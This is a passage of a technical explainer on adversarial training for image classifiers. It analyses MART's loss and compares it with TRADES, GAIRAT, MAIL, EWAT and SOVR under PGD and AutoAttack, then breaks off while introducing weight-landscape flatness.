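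A correctly classified image can have a larger soft weight than a misclassified one. A misclassified image always has a weight of at least 0.5, because some wrong class is at least as probable as the true one, but with ten classes, a correctly classified image can have any weight from 0 to nearly 0.9. For example, with the true class listed first, a correct prediction of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) gives a weight of 0.60, while a wrong prediction of (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) gives 0.55.

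The weight increases as the network's confidence in the true label falls. This is arguably an improvement on the original idea. The subset experiment never tested whether correctly classified images near the boundary matter as much as misclassified ones, and MART gives extra regularisation to many images of both kinds.

Putting the three replacements together gives the MART loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x_i'),y_i\big)+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i')\big)\cdot\big(1-p_{y_i}(x_i)\big)\Big\}$$

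The factor λ sets the overall strength of the regulariser and is the same for every image. Only the KL term is multiplied by the soft weight. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) stresses that the method it introduced, GAIRAT, differs by weighting the adversarial loss directly.

BCE penalises the network more heavily for mislabelled training examples than ordinary cross-entropy does. If the network assigns high probability to "cat" for a cat image that the dataset labels as a dog, both parts of BCE are large, and the penalty is nearly twice the cross-entropy.

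### The training loop

Each update of the weights takes four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD from a random start to raise the ordinary cross-entropy, as in standard adversarial training.
3. Compute the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images, and from them the BCE, the KL divergence and the soft weight.
4. Hold the attacked images fixed and take one gradient step on the weights to lower the MART loss.

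The attack raises the cross-entropy, but the weight update lowers a different function. MART is therefore not a true min-max problem, and Danskin's theorem would not justify its weight updates even if the theorem's other conditions held. The mismatch seems harmless in practice, since an image with a high cross-entropy usually has a high BCE too, and Wang and colleagues saw no benefit from attacking with the KL divergence instead.

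The added cost is small. MART needs about one more gradient computation per update than standard adversarial training, for the clean images.

### Comparison with TRADES

MART and TRADES both combine a classification loss with a KL regulariser, but they differ in every other component.

| | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | Cross-entropy on the clean image | BCE on the attacked image |
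| Regulariser | KL between clean and attacked predictions | The same KL |
| Strength of the regulariser | β for every image | λ(1 − p_y(x)), different for each image |
| Quantity the attack raises | KL | Cross-entropy |

MART applies the label directly to the attacked image, whereas in TRADES the label affects the attacked prediction only through the clean prediction. The clean image has no separate classification loss in MART and appears only in the regulariser, so natural accuracy has to come mainly from the similarity between the clean image and its attacked version.

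MART is closer in structure to adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018. Wang and colleagues write the logit pairing loss as the cross-entropy on the attacked image plus λ times the squared distance between the clean and attacked predictions. MART replaces the cross-entropy with BCE and the squared distance with the KL divergence, then adds the soft weight.

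### A worked example

This example uses two images from class 1 of a three-class problem, with λ = 5 and natural logarithms. The network classifies the first clean image correctly, and the attack lowers its confidence without changing the predicted class. The network misclassifies the second clean image as class 2, and the attack makes it more confident in that mistake.

| | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
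|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) |
| Attacked prediction | (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) |
| Cross-entropy part of BCE | 0.60 | 2.30 |
| Margin part of BCE | 0.43 | 1.61 |
| BCE | 1.03 | 3.91 |
| KL divergence | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Soft weight | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Weighted regulariser | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| MART loss | 1.18 | 4.46 |

The attack changes the prediction more for the correctly classified image, so that image's KL divergence is nearly twice as large. But the soft weight is seven times as large for the misclassified image, so its MART regulariser is almost four times as large. With β = 5 and the same predictions, the TRADES regulariser would instead be larger for the correctly classified image, at 1.47 compared with 0.78 for the misclassified one.

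BCE still accounts for most of the MART loss in both cases, and the regulariser makes up about an eighth. The regulariser contributes a larger share of the gradient with respect to the true class's logit on the attacked image, at 19% in the correctly classified case and 35% in the misclassified case.

### Side effects of the formula

With only two classes, one minus the wrong class's probability is p_y, so the margin term equals the cross-entropy and BCE is exactly twice the cross-entropy. BCE's extra sensitivity to a strong wrong class, and any benefit from it, therefore requires three or more classes. Doubling the main loss has the same effect on the balance between the two terms as halving λ, so in a two-class problem MART with λ = 5 is equivalent to cross-entropy with a weighted KL term at λ = 2.5, apart from a change in the learning rate.

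A second effect comes from the stability term. For a misclassified image, the KL divergence pulls the attacked prediction towards a clean prediction that is itself wrong. In the worked example this helps at first, because the clean prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.30 and the attacked prediction only 0.10. Once the attacked prediction gives the true class more than 0.30, the KL term pulls that probability back down while BCE keeps pushing it up.

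The balance between the main loss and the KL term depends on which main loss is used. Suppose the clean prediction stayed at (0.30, 0.60, 0.10). The attacked prediction that minimizes the MART loss would be about (0.53, 0.38, 0.09), which is correct. With ordinary cross-entropy in place of BCE, it would be about (0.46, 0.47, 0.08), which is narrowly wrong. With the TRADES loss, it would equal the clean prediction. The extra push from BCE outweighs the pull of the KL term here, but it would not for λ above about 9. This calculation is a simplification, because the clean prediction also changes in real training.

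Altinisik and colleagues describe the same tension geometrically. In their account, MART fills the space around a misclassified image with new examples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one. Fitting both may distort the network's decision boundary. The calculation above suggests that this risk depends on λ and on how wrong the clean prediction is, so it need not affect every misclassified image.

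The soft weight has a side effect because it depends on the network's parameters. Training can lower the regulariser either by making the two predictions agree or by raising p_y(x), which shrinks the soft weight. The second happens only if the gradient passes through the soft weight. It does in the published algorithm, where the update differentiates the whole loss with only the attacked image fixed, and Wang and colleagues say that the soft weights can be learned jointly with the rest of the network.

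This gives MART a small incentive to classify clean images correctly, but the KL term can work against it. If the gradient also passes through the clean prediction, the KL divergence can fall by moving the clean prediction towards the attacked one. For the misclassified image in the example, the KL term pushes the true class's logit on the clean image down with a strength of 0.99, while the soft weight pushes it up with a strength of only 0.16. For the correctly classified image, the upward push is slightly stronger, at 0.13 against 0.09. The incentive is therefore weakest for misclassified images, where the clean prediction has to improve indirectly through BCE.

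Treating the clean prediction as a constant would remove this downward pull. The 2022 PAC-Bayesian paper does this when it analyses the curvature of MART's regulariser, which then behaves like the one in TRADES. Including the gradient through the clean prediction adds another term, which the paper leaves for future work.

### Which parts matter

Wang and colleagues tested each component with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using λ = 6. They trained on PGD-10 examples with a step size of ε/4, cut the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90, and measured robust accuracy under PGD-20 throughout. They plot the results as curves without giving final values, so readers can see only the direction and rough size of each effect.

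| Change to MART | Effect on robust test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the soft weight, the KL term or both | Significantly lower |
| Replace BCE with cross-entropy | Lower throughout training |
| Compute BCE on clean images | Severe overfitting late in training |
| Attack with KL instead of cross-entropy | No benefit |
| Apply the regulariser to 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of images | Rises steadily with the share |

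The soft weight seemed to improve robustness by a roughly constant amount throughout training, while the KL term seemed mainly to reduce overfitting after epoch 80. The poor result for BCE on clean images shows that MART depends on applying the label to the attacked image, which TRADES does not do.

Replacing BCE with ordinary cross-entropy also substantially reduced robustness. BCE applies to every attacked image, whether or not the network classifies the clean image correctly, so part of MART's robustness does not come from singling out misclassified examples.

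The evidence for the soft weight is harder to interpret, because removing it while keeping λ at 6 also makes the regulariser much stronger. An image with p_y(x) = 0.7 has a weight of 0.3, so without the weight its KL term more than triples. The drop in robustness could come from too much regularisation overall rather than from directing it at the wrong images. A fairer test would choose a new λ for the version without the weight, or give every image the average weight.

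The test that applies MART's regulariser to different shares of the data has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues chose the regularised images at random, so the steady rise in robustness shows only that regularising more images helps. They, however, take it as confirmation that distinguishing misclassified from correctly classified images helps. They could have tested this by regularising only images with high soft weights in one run and the same number with low soft weights in another.

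The later GAIRAT paper multiplied MART's KL term by GAIRAT's weights, which depend on how easily PGD can fool the network on each image, and found little effect. This suggests that the exact distribution of the KL term among images is not critical, though it does not test MART's own weight directly, since that factor presumably stayed in place.

Wang and colleagues also varied λ, and the corresponding factor β in TRADES, from 0.5 to 50. MART had higher robust accuracy across the range, and its accuracy changed less. Part of this stability probably comes from the form of the loss. MART's regulariser shrinks as the network becomes confident on an image, so a large λ has less effect on images already learned. MART also trains on attacked images directly, so it does not depend on the regulariser for all its robustness. In TRADES, only the regulariser involves the attacked image, so a small β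 leaves little robust training.

### The results as first published

For the main comparison on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with λ = 5 for MART and 4 for TRADES. The table includes Dynamic, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which controls how closely the training attack approaches its maximum. The attack labelled CW uses PGD to optimise a loss from Carlini and Wagner based on gaps between logits.

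| Method | Natural | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.44% | 61.89% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
| MMA | 84.76% | 62.08% | 48.33% | 45.77% |
| Dynamic | 83.33% | 62.47% | 49.40% | 46.94% |
| TRADES | 82.90% | 62.82% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
| MART | 83.07% | 65.65% | 55.57% | 54.87% |

MART beat TRADES by 5.3 points under PGD-20 and by 6.6 under CW, with almost the same natural accuracy. On MNIST, where the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, MART led by only 1.9 points under PGD-20, 96.48% against 94.58%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gain is smaller because MNIST is easier and leaves fewer misclassified images for MART to act on. The result is consistent with that explanation, but with TRADES already at 94.58%, any method had less room to improve.

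They then trained a Wide ResNet with 34 layers, WideResNet-34-10, and reported both the best and last checkpoints.

| Method | Natural | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | PGD-100, best | PGD-100, last | CW, best | CW, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 51.55% | 49.03% | 50.73% | 48.47% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 55.68% | 51.27% | 51.98% | 51.12% |
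| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 57.88% | 55.04% | 54.58% | 54.53% |

The paper emphasises the last checkpoint, where MART led standard adversarial training by about eight points and TRADES by about four under PGD-20. Early stopping narrows these leads to 5.9 and 2.2 points at the best checkpoints, which came just after the first cut in the learning rate. MART also overfitted less under PGD-20, losing 1.2 points by the end of training, compared with 3.2 for TRADES and 3.4 for standard training.

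MART's last checkpoint lost another 2.4 points when the attack went from 20 steps to 100, so its PGD-20 accuracy overstated its robustness. At the best checkpoints, switching from PGD-20 to CW lowered MART's accuracy by 4.0 points and standard training's by only 2.0, which reduced MART's lead to 3.9 points. The ResNet-18 trained with MART also scored slightly higher under CW than the much larger Wide ResNet, 54.87% against 54.58%. Larger networks usually do better, so differences in the training settings may have affected one of the two results.

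MART can also use unlabelled images. An ordinary network trained on the labelled data assigns each extra image a pseudo-label, its best guess at the class, which MART uses as the true label y in both BCE and the soft weight. The total loss is the MART loss over the labelled images plus γ times the MART loss over the unlabelled ones. Wang and colleagues compared this version with two semi-supervised methods from 2019. RST applies the TRADES loss to both labelled and unlabelled images, and UAT++ combines cross-entropy on the attacked images with a KL regulariser. All three methods used extra photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset and were tested against 20-step attacks.

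| Method | 100,000 extra images: natural | Robust | 500,000 extra images: natural | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 86.04% | 59.41% | 86.21% | 62.76% |
| RST | 88.24% | 59.60% | 89.70% | 63.10% |
| MART | 86.68% | 61.88% | 86.30% | 65.04% |

(The networks were WideResNet-34-8 for the smaller set and WideResNet-28-10 for the larger one, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.)

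With 500,000 extra images, MART gained 1.9 points of robust accuracy over RST but lost 3.4 points of natural accuracy. This is a different position on the trade-off between the two, and a higher β might have moved RST in the same direction. Pseudo-labels also make the soft weight ambiguous, because a high weight may mean that the image is hard or only that the first network guessed its class wrongly.

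Wang and colleagues checked for obfuscated gradients, a failure in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust. PGD-20 fooled their MART networks more often than FGSM did, and attacks with full access to the network succeeded more often than attacks transferred from another network. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, did no better than PGD. These checks make a complete failure of the gradients unlikely, but they cannot show that PGD-20 is close to the strongest possible attack. MART's ranking against its rivals changed under later, stronger attacks.

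## How MART and later weighting schemes hold up under stronger attacks

MART's lead over standard adversarial training and TRADES depends on the attack. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which introduced AWP, tests all three methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10.

| Method | Natural | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
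| Standard adversarial training | 86.07% | 61.76% | 56.10% | 55.79% | 54.19% | 61.40% | 52.60% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 61.32% | 56.33% | 56.07% | 54.20% | 61.10% | 53.08% |
| MART | 84.17% | 61.61% | 58.56% | 57.88% | 54.58% | 58.90% | 51.10% |

(Each robust accuracy is the best that any checkpoint reached against that attack, so one row may combine several checkpoints.)

Under PGD-20, MART beats standard adversarial training by 2.5 points of robust accuracy and TRADES by 2.2. Under AutoAttack it is the least robust of the three, 1.5 points behind standard adversarial training and 2.0 behind TRADES. MART's accuracy falls 7.5 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, compared with 3.5 for standard adversarial training and 3.3 for TRADES.

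The attack's loss function matters much more here than its number of steps. Going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowers MART's robust accuracy by only 0.7 points. Switching from PGD-100 to CW, which also takes 100 steps, changes only the loss. That lowers MART's accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for standard training and 1.9 for TRADES. AutoAttack lowers MART's accuracy by another 3.5 points, and that of the other two by less than half as much.

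Part of MART's original lead also came from a weak baseline. Standard adversarial training reached 52.68% under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint in the MART paper, but it reaches 56.10% here. MART's natural, PGD and CW figures match the MART paper's to two decimal places, so they presumably come from the same network. The stronger baseline therefore cuts MART's lead under PGD-20 from 5.9 points to 2.5.

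Later evaluations agree closely on how far MART falls behind standard adversarial training. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports AutoAttack accuracies of 50.9% for MART, 52.3% for early-stopped standard adversarial training and 52.5% for TRADES. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports averages over three training runs per method, with MART 1.5 points behind standard adversarial training on a WideResNet-34-10 and 1.1 points behind on a PreAct ResNet-18. These results are hard to attribute to rivalry, because Yisen Wang, the first author of the MART paper, also co-wrote the AWP paper, and two other MART authors, Xingjun Ma and James Bailey, co-wrote *Imbalanced Gradients*.

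MART still outperforms some versions of standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. In tests by Ma and colleagues, standard adversarial training without early stopping reached only 44.5% accuracy, more than six points below MART. In tests by Kanai and colleagues on other datasets, MART slightly outperformed early-stopped standard training. It reached 46.9% against 45.6% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and 23.9% against 23.7% on CIFAR-100, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. But MART's natural accuracy was about three to four points lower in all of these comparisons.

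The reversal is larger with unlabelled data. With 500,000 extra images, MART led RST by 1.9 points under a 20-step attack, but on RobustBench it trails RST by 3.2 points under AutoAttack (56.29% against 59.53%). The RobustBench entries may not be exactly the networks in the original comparison.

### Why the gradient checks missed the problem

MART passed the three checks that Wang and colleagues ran for obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. PGD-20 was a stronger attack than FGSM, attacks with full access to the model were stronger than transferred ones, and SPSA was no stronger than PGD.

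These checks can detect broken gradients, but an attack can also fail because it follows an accurate gradient of an unhelpful loss. FGSM and PGD usually maximize the same cross-entropy loss, so if that loss leads away from the nearest adversarial example, PGD will still outperform FGSM, but both will miss the example. SPSA has the same weakness if it estimates the gradient of a similarly misleading loss. Transferred attacks tend to be weak against any adversarially trained network, so outperforming them shows little.

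Ma and colleagues showed this on four other defences. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network misclassified under each attack, with AutoAttack accuracies converted to error rates.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Transferred PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 23.06% | 27.52% | 10.89% | 24.80% | 63.54% |
| Feature scattering | 22.60% | 31.36% | 11.11% | 28.20% | 63.35% |
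| Bilateral | 28.90% | 39.05% | 9.23% | 36.00% | 63.39% |
| Sensible | 27.29% | 40.14% | 9.90% | 37.90% | 65.81% |

All four networks pass the checks that Wang and colleagues used and two others. PGD fools them on every image when it can change the pixels without limit, and a search of 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images that had resisted PGD found no adversarial examples. AutoAttack still fools them on nearly two thirds of the test images.

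SPSA had been failing largely because of its loss. When Ma and colleagues changed the loss but kept the same number of queries, its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% on the first network and from 28.2% to 45.6% on the second.

The AWP paper's table contains a hint of the same problem in MART. Robust accuracy was about five points higher under SPSA than under PGD-20 for standard training and TRADES, but only 0.3 points higher for MART. MART technically passes the check, since SPSA was no stronger than PGD, but SPSA ranked it below the other two methods, as AutoAttack did. Comparing the gap between the two attacks across methods would have revealed more than checking only which attack was stronger.

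### Imbalanced gradients

Ma and colleagues traced such failures to the way an attack's loss combines two aims. Let z_y be the logit of the true class and z_max the highest logit of any wrong class. The margin loss is

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}=z_{\max}-z_y$$

and the attack succeeds once this is above zero. Its gradient is the sum of one part that raises z_max and another that lowers z_y. Imbalanced gradients occur when the two parts disagree and the larger one pulls the attack in a poor direction.

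In a toy example, a single input value starts at 0 and may move by up to 2 in either direction. The true class's logit falls steeply to the right, while the wrong class's logit rises less steeply to the left, so the combined gradient points right. An attack that follows this gradient reaches +2, where the classifier is still correct, and misses the adversarial example at −2.

Their Margin Decomposition attack gets around this by first attacking the two terms of the margin loss separately. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it either raises z_max or lowers z_y, alternating between restarts, and for the last 80 it uses the full margin loss. Each stage begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and gradually shortens them.

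This attack lowered MART's robust accuracy to 51.5%, from 55.8% under PGD. The 4.3-point drop was larger than for TRADES (2.2) or early-stopped standard training (2.9), but far smaller than for the four defences above, which lost between 20 and 30 points. Ma and colleagues call a network susceptible to imbalanced gradients if its robust accuracy falls more than two points below the result of the best existing single attack. Six networks met this criterion, but MART fell by only 1.4 points, so imbalance explains at most part of its weakness.

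Experiments with label smoothing suggest where some of MART's apparent gain under PGD could come from. Label smoothing trains the network to give a small, equal probability to every wrong class. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2% but slightly lowered accuracy under Margin Decomposition, from 44.7% to 44.5%, so the gain under PGD did not reflect greater robustness. MART's boosted cross-entropy may have a similar, weaker effect, because its margin term lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class and so evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. Training MART with and without the margin term and comparing the results under both attacks would test this conjecture.

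### GAIRAT and the scale of the logits

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), published later in 2020, weights examples more aggressively than MART, because GAIRAT's weights multiply the classification loss and not just a regulariser.

The argument for it in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* starts from limited capacity. Even large networks struggle to fit attacked images, so they should spend their capacity on images near the decision boundary. In ordinary training, the loss does this automatically because hard examples have large losses. Adversarial training teaches the network to avoid large losses on attacked images, and the loss then separates important images from unimportant ones less well. GAIRAT needs another measure, and it uses the number of PGD steps, κ, for which the network still classifies the image correctly. With K steps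 in total, the weight is

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(s+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The setting s shifts the whole curve, and a very large s gives every image the same weight, as in standard adversarial training. With s = 0 and K = 10, an image that the network misclassifies from the start gets a weight of almost 1. An image that withstands three attack steps gets 0.98, and one that withstands seven gets 0.018. GAIRAT then rescales the weights in each batch so that they average 1. In the main experiment, this weighting began after 30 epochs, because distances to the boundary are not very informative while the network is still inaccurate.

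Rescaling makes the weights very unequal. Suppose that, in a batch of 100 images, the network misclassifies 20 before any attack and the other 80 withstand seven attack steps. After rescaling, each of the 20 has a weight of about 4.7 and each of the 80 about 0.08. The 80 easy images then contribute less than a tenth of the total weight.

GAIRAT seemed to work very well under PGD. With a WideResNet-32-10 at its best checkpoint, it reached 57.8% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 52.0% for standard adversarial training, and lost only 1.2 points of natural accuracy. It still led by 4.3 points under PGD+, which runs 40 steps from each of five random starts.

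In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) eliminated GAIRAT's lead over standard training by multiplying all the network's logits by 10 before the softmax while computing the attack. This changes the gradient of the cross-entropy but not the network's predictions, since the same class still has the highest logit.

| Method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
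|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

(The columns without scaling are the last-checkpoint results from the GAIRAT paper.)

Hitaj and colleagues tried scales from 0.01 to 100. The unscaled attack was the most effective against standard training and FAT, but a scale of 10 was the most effective against GAIRAT, lowering its accuracy under PGD-20 by about ten points more than the unscaled attack did. When each method faces the most effective of these attacks against it, GAIRAT is nearly three points less robust than standard training. Raising the number of PGD steps to 200 had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so the usual way of strengthening an attack would not have exposed this weakness.

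The gradient of the cross-entropy shows why scaling can help. For an attacked image x' with true class y, it is

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\big(\nabla_{x'} z_k-\nabla_{x'} z_y\big)$$

PGD pushes towards every wrong class at once, in proportion to each class's probability. If these probabilities are nearly equal, the pushes may partly cancel. For example, suppose the true class has probability 0.30 and the four wrong classes have 0.20, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16. The most probable wrong class then gets 29% of the total weight. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises its share to 67%, so the attack concentrates on that class. Networks that are too confident need the opposite change, so Croce and Hein strengthened PGD by dividing the logits.

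Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on their retrained network, but Kanai and colleagues later ran it on their own GAIRAT networks. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with GAIRAT reached 41.8%, ten points below standard adversarial training. An earlier GAIRAT network trained with extra pseudo-labelled data had reached 59% under AutoAttack, but RST did about as well with extra data and without GAIRAT's weights. The GAIRAT paper concedes that the method cannot perform equally well against all attacks, and argues that training on one attack cannot be expected to protect against every other. This defence is less convincing when standard adversarial training on the same attack generalises better.

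### MAIL and entropy weighting

Counting PGD steps is a crude way to measure distance from the boundary, since the answer can only be a whole number and depends on the path the attack takes. Margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), which Liu, Han and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the network's probabilities on the attacked image instead. As Kanai and colleagues write it, the probabilistic margin is

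$$\mathrm{PM}=p_y(x')-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')$$

and the weight is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,a(\mathrm{PM}-b)}}$$

The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the attack succeeds. The weight is one half when the margin equals b, and a controls how sharply the weight changes there. With a = 10 and b = 0, an image with a margin of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.007, and one with a margin of −0.5 gets 0.993. As in GAIRAT, these weights multiply the cross-entropy and are relative to those of the other images.

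A finer measure did not solve the problem. The table gives Kanai and colleagues' AutoAttack accuracies, averaged over three runs, with early stopping for every method. The SVHN and CIFAR-100 results are for a PreAct ResNet-18.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
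| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 23.2% |
| MART | 46.9% | 50.4% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| MMA | 37.2% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 18.4% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| EWAT | 48.2% | 51.6% | 47.6% | 23.5% |
| SOVR | 49.4% | 53.1% | 48.5% | 24.3% |
| TRADES with SOVR | 49.8% | 53.3% | 49.9% | 24.6% |

MAIL does somewhat better than GAIRAT in three of the four columns, but it trails standard training by four to nine points in all four. MMA does about as badly.

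Entropy-weighted adversarial training (EWAT), which Kim, Tack and colleagues proposed in 2021, is an exception. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. They noticed that GAIRAT and MART produce high-entropy predictions and suggested that this makes both methods weak, so EWAT gives more weight to images with such predictions. EWAT also multiplies the cross-entropy by a weight, but it roughly matches standard training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and beats it by two points on SVHN. Weighting the main loss is therefore not always harmful, although it rarely helps much.

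### Small logit margins

Kanai and colleagues offer a more direct explanation than entropy, based on logit margins. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. An attack has to bring this margin below zero, and the difficulty depends on the margin's size and on how fast the logits can change as the image changes.

They make this precise with a Lipschitz constant L_k for each class, a limit on how much that class's logit can change per unit of ℓ∞ distance. If L is the largest of these constants and L_y belongs to the true class, no permitted attack can succeed when

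$$z_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}z_k(x)\ \ge\ (L+L_y)\,\epsilon$$

Within distance ε, the true class's logit can fall by at most L_yε and any other can rise by at most Lε. If the margin is at least the sum of these two bounds, no other class's logit can exceed the true class's.

They then plotted the logit margins of the attacked CIFAR-10 training images. Standard adversarial training produced two peaks, one of easy images with large margins and one of difficult images with margins near zero. The methods that focus on important images, among which they include MART and MMA, produced a single, sharper peak near zero. These methods had mostly lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the difficult ones.

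This fits how GAIRAT weights images. It gives easy images very little weight, so training does little to keep them far from the boundary, and the network becomes vulnerable around images that standard training would have protected. It also fits the size of the damage. GAIRAT and MAIL reduce the whole classification loss on easy images, whereas MART reduces only its regulariser there and loses much less accuracy under AutoAttack.

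Results from AutoAttack's individual attacks also fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, almost all of these methods beat standard training under PGD and under APGD with cross-entropy loss. They fell behind only in the worst case over all of AutoAttack's attacks. APGD chooses its step size automatically, so a poor step size cannot be the main reason that PGD overestimates their robustness.

Small logit margins cannot be the whole cause, however. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would make its margins ten times larger but leave its robustness unchanged, because the Lipschitz constants would also grow tenfold. Robustness depends on the margin relative to how fast the logits change. Kanai and colleagues therefore also counted the images that fail the inequality above, using the gradient norm at each image in place of the Lipschitz constants, which are too hard to compute. Most of the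 weighted methods had more such images than standard training, and methods with more of them tended to have lower AutoAttack accuracy. A gradient at one point can underestimate how fast the logits change nearby, so this count is only a rough guide to robustness.

### Changing the loss on hard images

If this diagnosis is right, a better method would enlarge the margins of difficult images and leave the easy ones alone. Multiplying the cross-entropy by a larger weight is a poor way to do it. Kanai and colleagues show why in a simplified problem where training moves the logits directly, starting from zero. With K classes and a weight w, the logit margin after a long training time t is approximately

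$$\log K+\log w+\log t$$

Making the weight ten times larger adds only log 10, or about 2.3, to the margin, however long training continues. The cross-entropy's gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident, which cancels most of the larger weight's effect.

Their alternative is the one-versus-the-rest loss:

$$\mathrm{OVR}(z,y)=\log\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

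The cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, while the one-versus-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, pushing the true class's logit up and each wrong class's logit down independently. In the simplified problem, this makes the margin grow like 2 log t, so it eventually becomes twice as large as under the cross-entropy, regardless of the weights. In real adversarial training, the ratio of the two margins was 1.87 at the last epoch on CIFAR-10 and between 1.5 and 2 on other datasets.

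Switching one-versus-the-rest (SOVR) sorts each batch by logit margin. It applies the one-versus-the-rest loss, multiplied by a constant, to the images with the smallest margins and keeps the ordinary cross-entropy on the rest. For the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, applying the new loss to 40% of the batch worked best. Applying it to all the images gave larger margins but more overfitting, and robust accuracy fell. Focusing on hard images therefore seems to help, provided the easy images keep their full cross-entropy loss.

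SOVR beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack in all four settings, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and these differences were statistically significant. The comparison with TRADES is less clear. SOVR was ahead by 0.6 and 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, though the 0.2-point lead is within the variation between runs, and it was behind by 0.9 points on SVHN. Replacing the clean-image loss in TRADES with SOVR gave the best average in every column, again by small amounts. Kanai and colleagues chose the share of hard images and the constant separately for each dataset and network, which may account for some of these gains.

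ARoW, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness*, starts from TRADES and puts more of the regularisation on images where the network is less robust. It justifies this with an upper bound on the boundary risk, which corresponds to the boundary error in TRADES. MART instead derived its weights from a count that singled out misclassified images, which are not part of the boundary risk. ARoW's regulariser is still similar to MART's. Both methods change how much extra smoothing an image receives, so ARoW avoids GAIRAT's most damaging step, taking the classification loss away from easy images.

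Results under AutoAttack thus favour training harder on difficult images without reducing the weight on easy ones. GAIRAT and MAIL, which shift weight away from easy images most strongly, perform badly. MART shifts it less and does slightly worse than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, while EWAT roughly matches it. Only SOVR clearly improves on standard adversarial training across the datasets, and TRADES, which treats all images alike, comes close to SOVR or beats it.

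These gains are also small compared with those from other changes. On a WideResNet-34-10, SOVR raised the AutoAttack accuracy of standard adversarial training from 51.9% to 53.1%. Adding AWP instead raised it to 55.0%, although Kanai and colleagues used a somewhat different training setup for that run. SOVR and AWP together reached 56.0%, so most of the improvement came from perturbing the weights.

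## Flatness of the loss in weight space, and how it is measured

A classifier's loss depends on both its input and its weights, and can be flat in one but steep in the other. Adversarial training already flattens the loss with respect to the input. The weight loss landscape is the adversarial loss as a function of the weights, with the attack on every image recomputed whenever the weights change. Around a trained network, this landscape is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot.

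Flatness might help on new images because the training loss and the test loss are slightly different functions of the weights. Training ends near a minimum of the training loss, and the nearest minimum of the test loss is usually some distance away. In a flat landscape that distance raises the test loss only slightly, but in a sharp one it can raise it a lot. Earlier research had linked flat minima to good generalisation in ordinary training. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang looked for the same link in adversarial training and based AWP on what they found.

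### Plotting a slice of the landscape

Networks like these have millions of weights, so nobody can plot the whole landscape. Wu and colleagues plotted one-dimensional slices. They started from the trained weights w, moved along a random direction d, and recorded the adversarial loss ρ, the average worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to lower:

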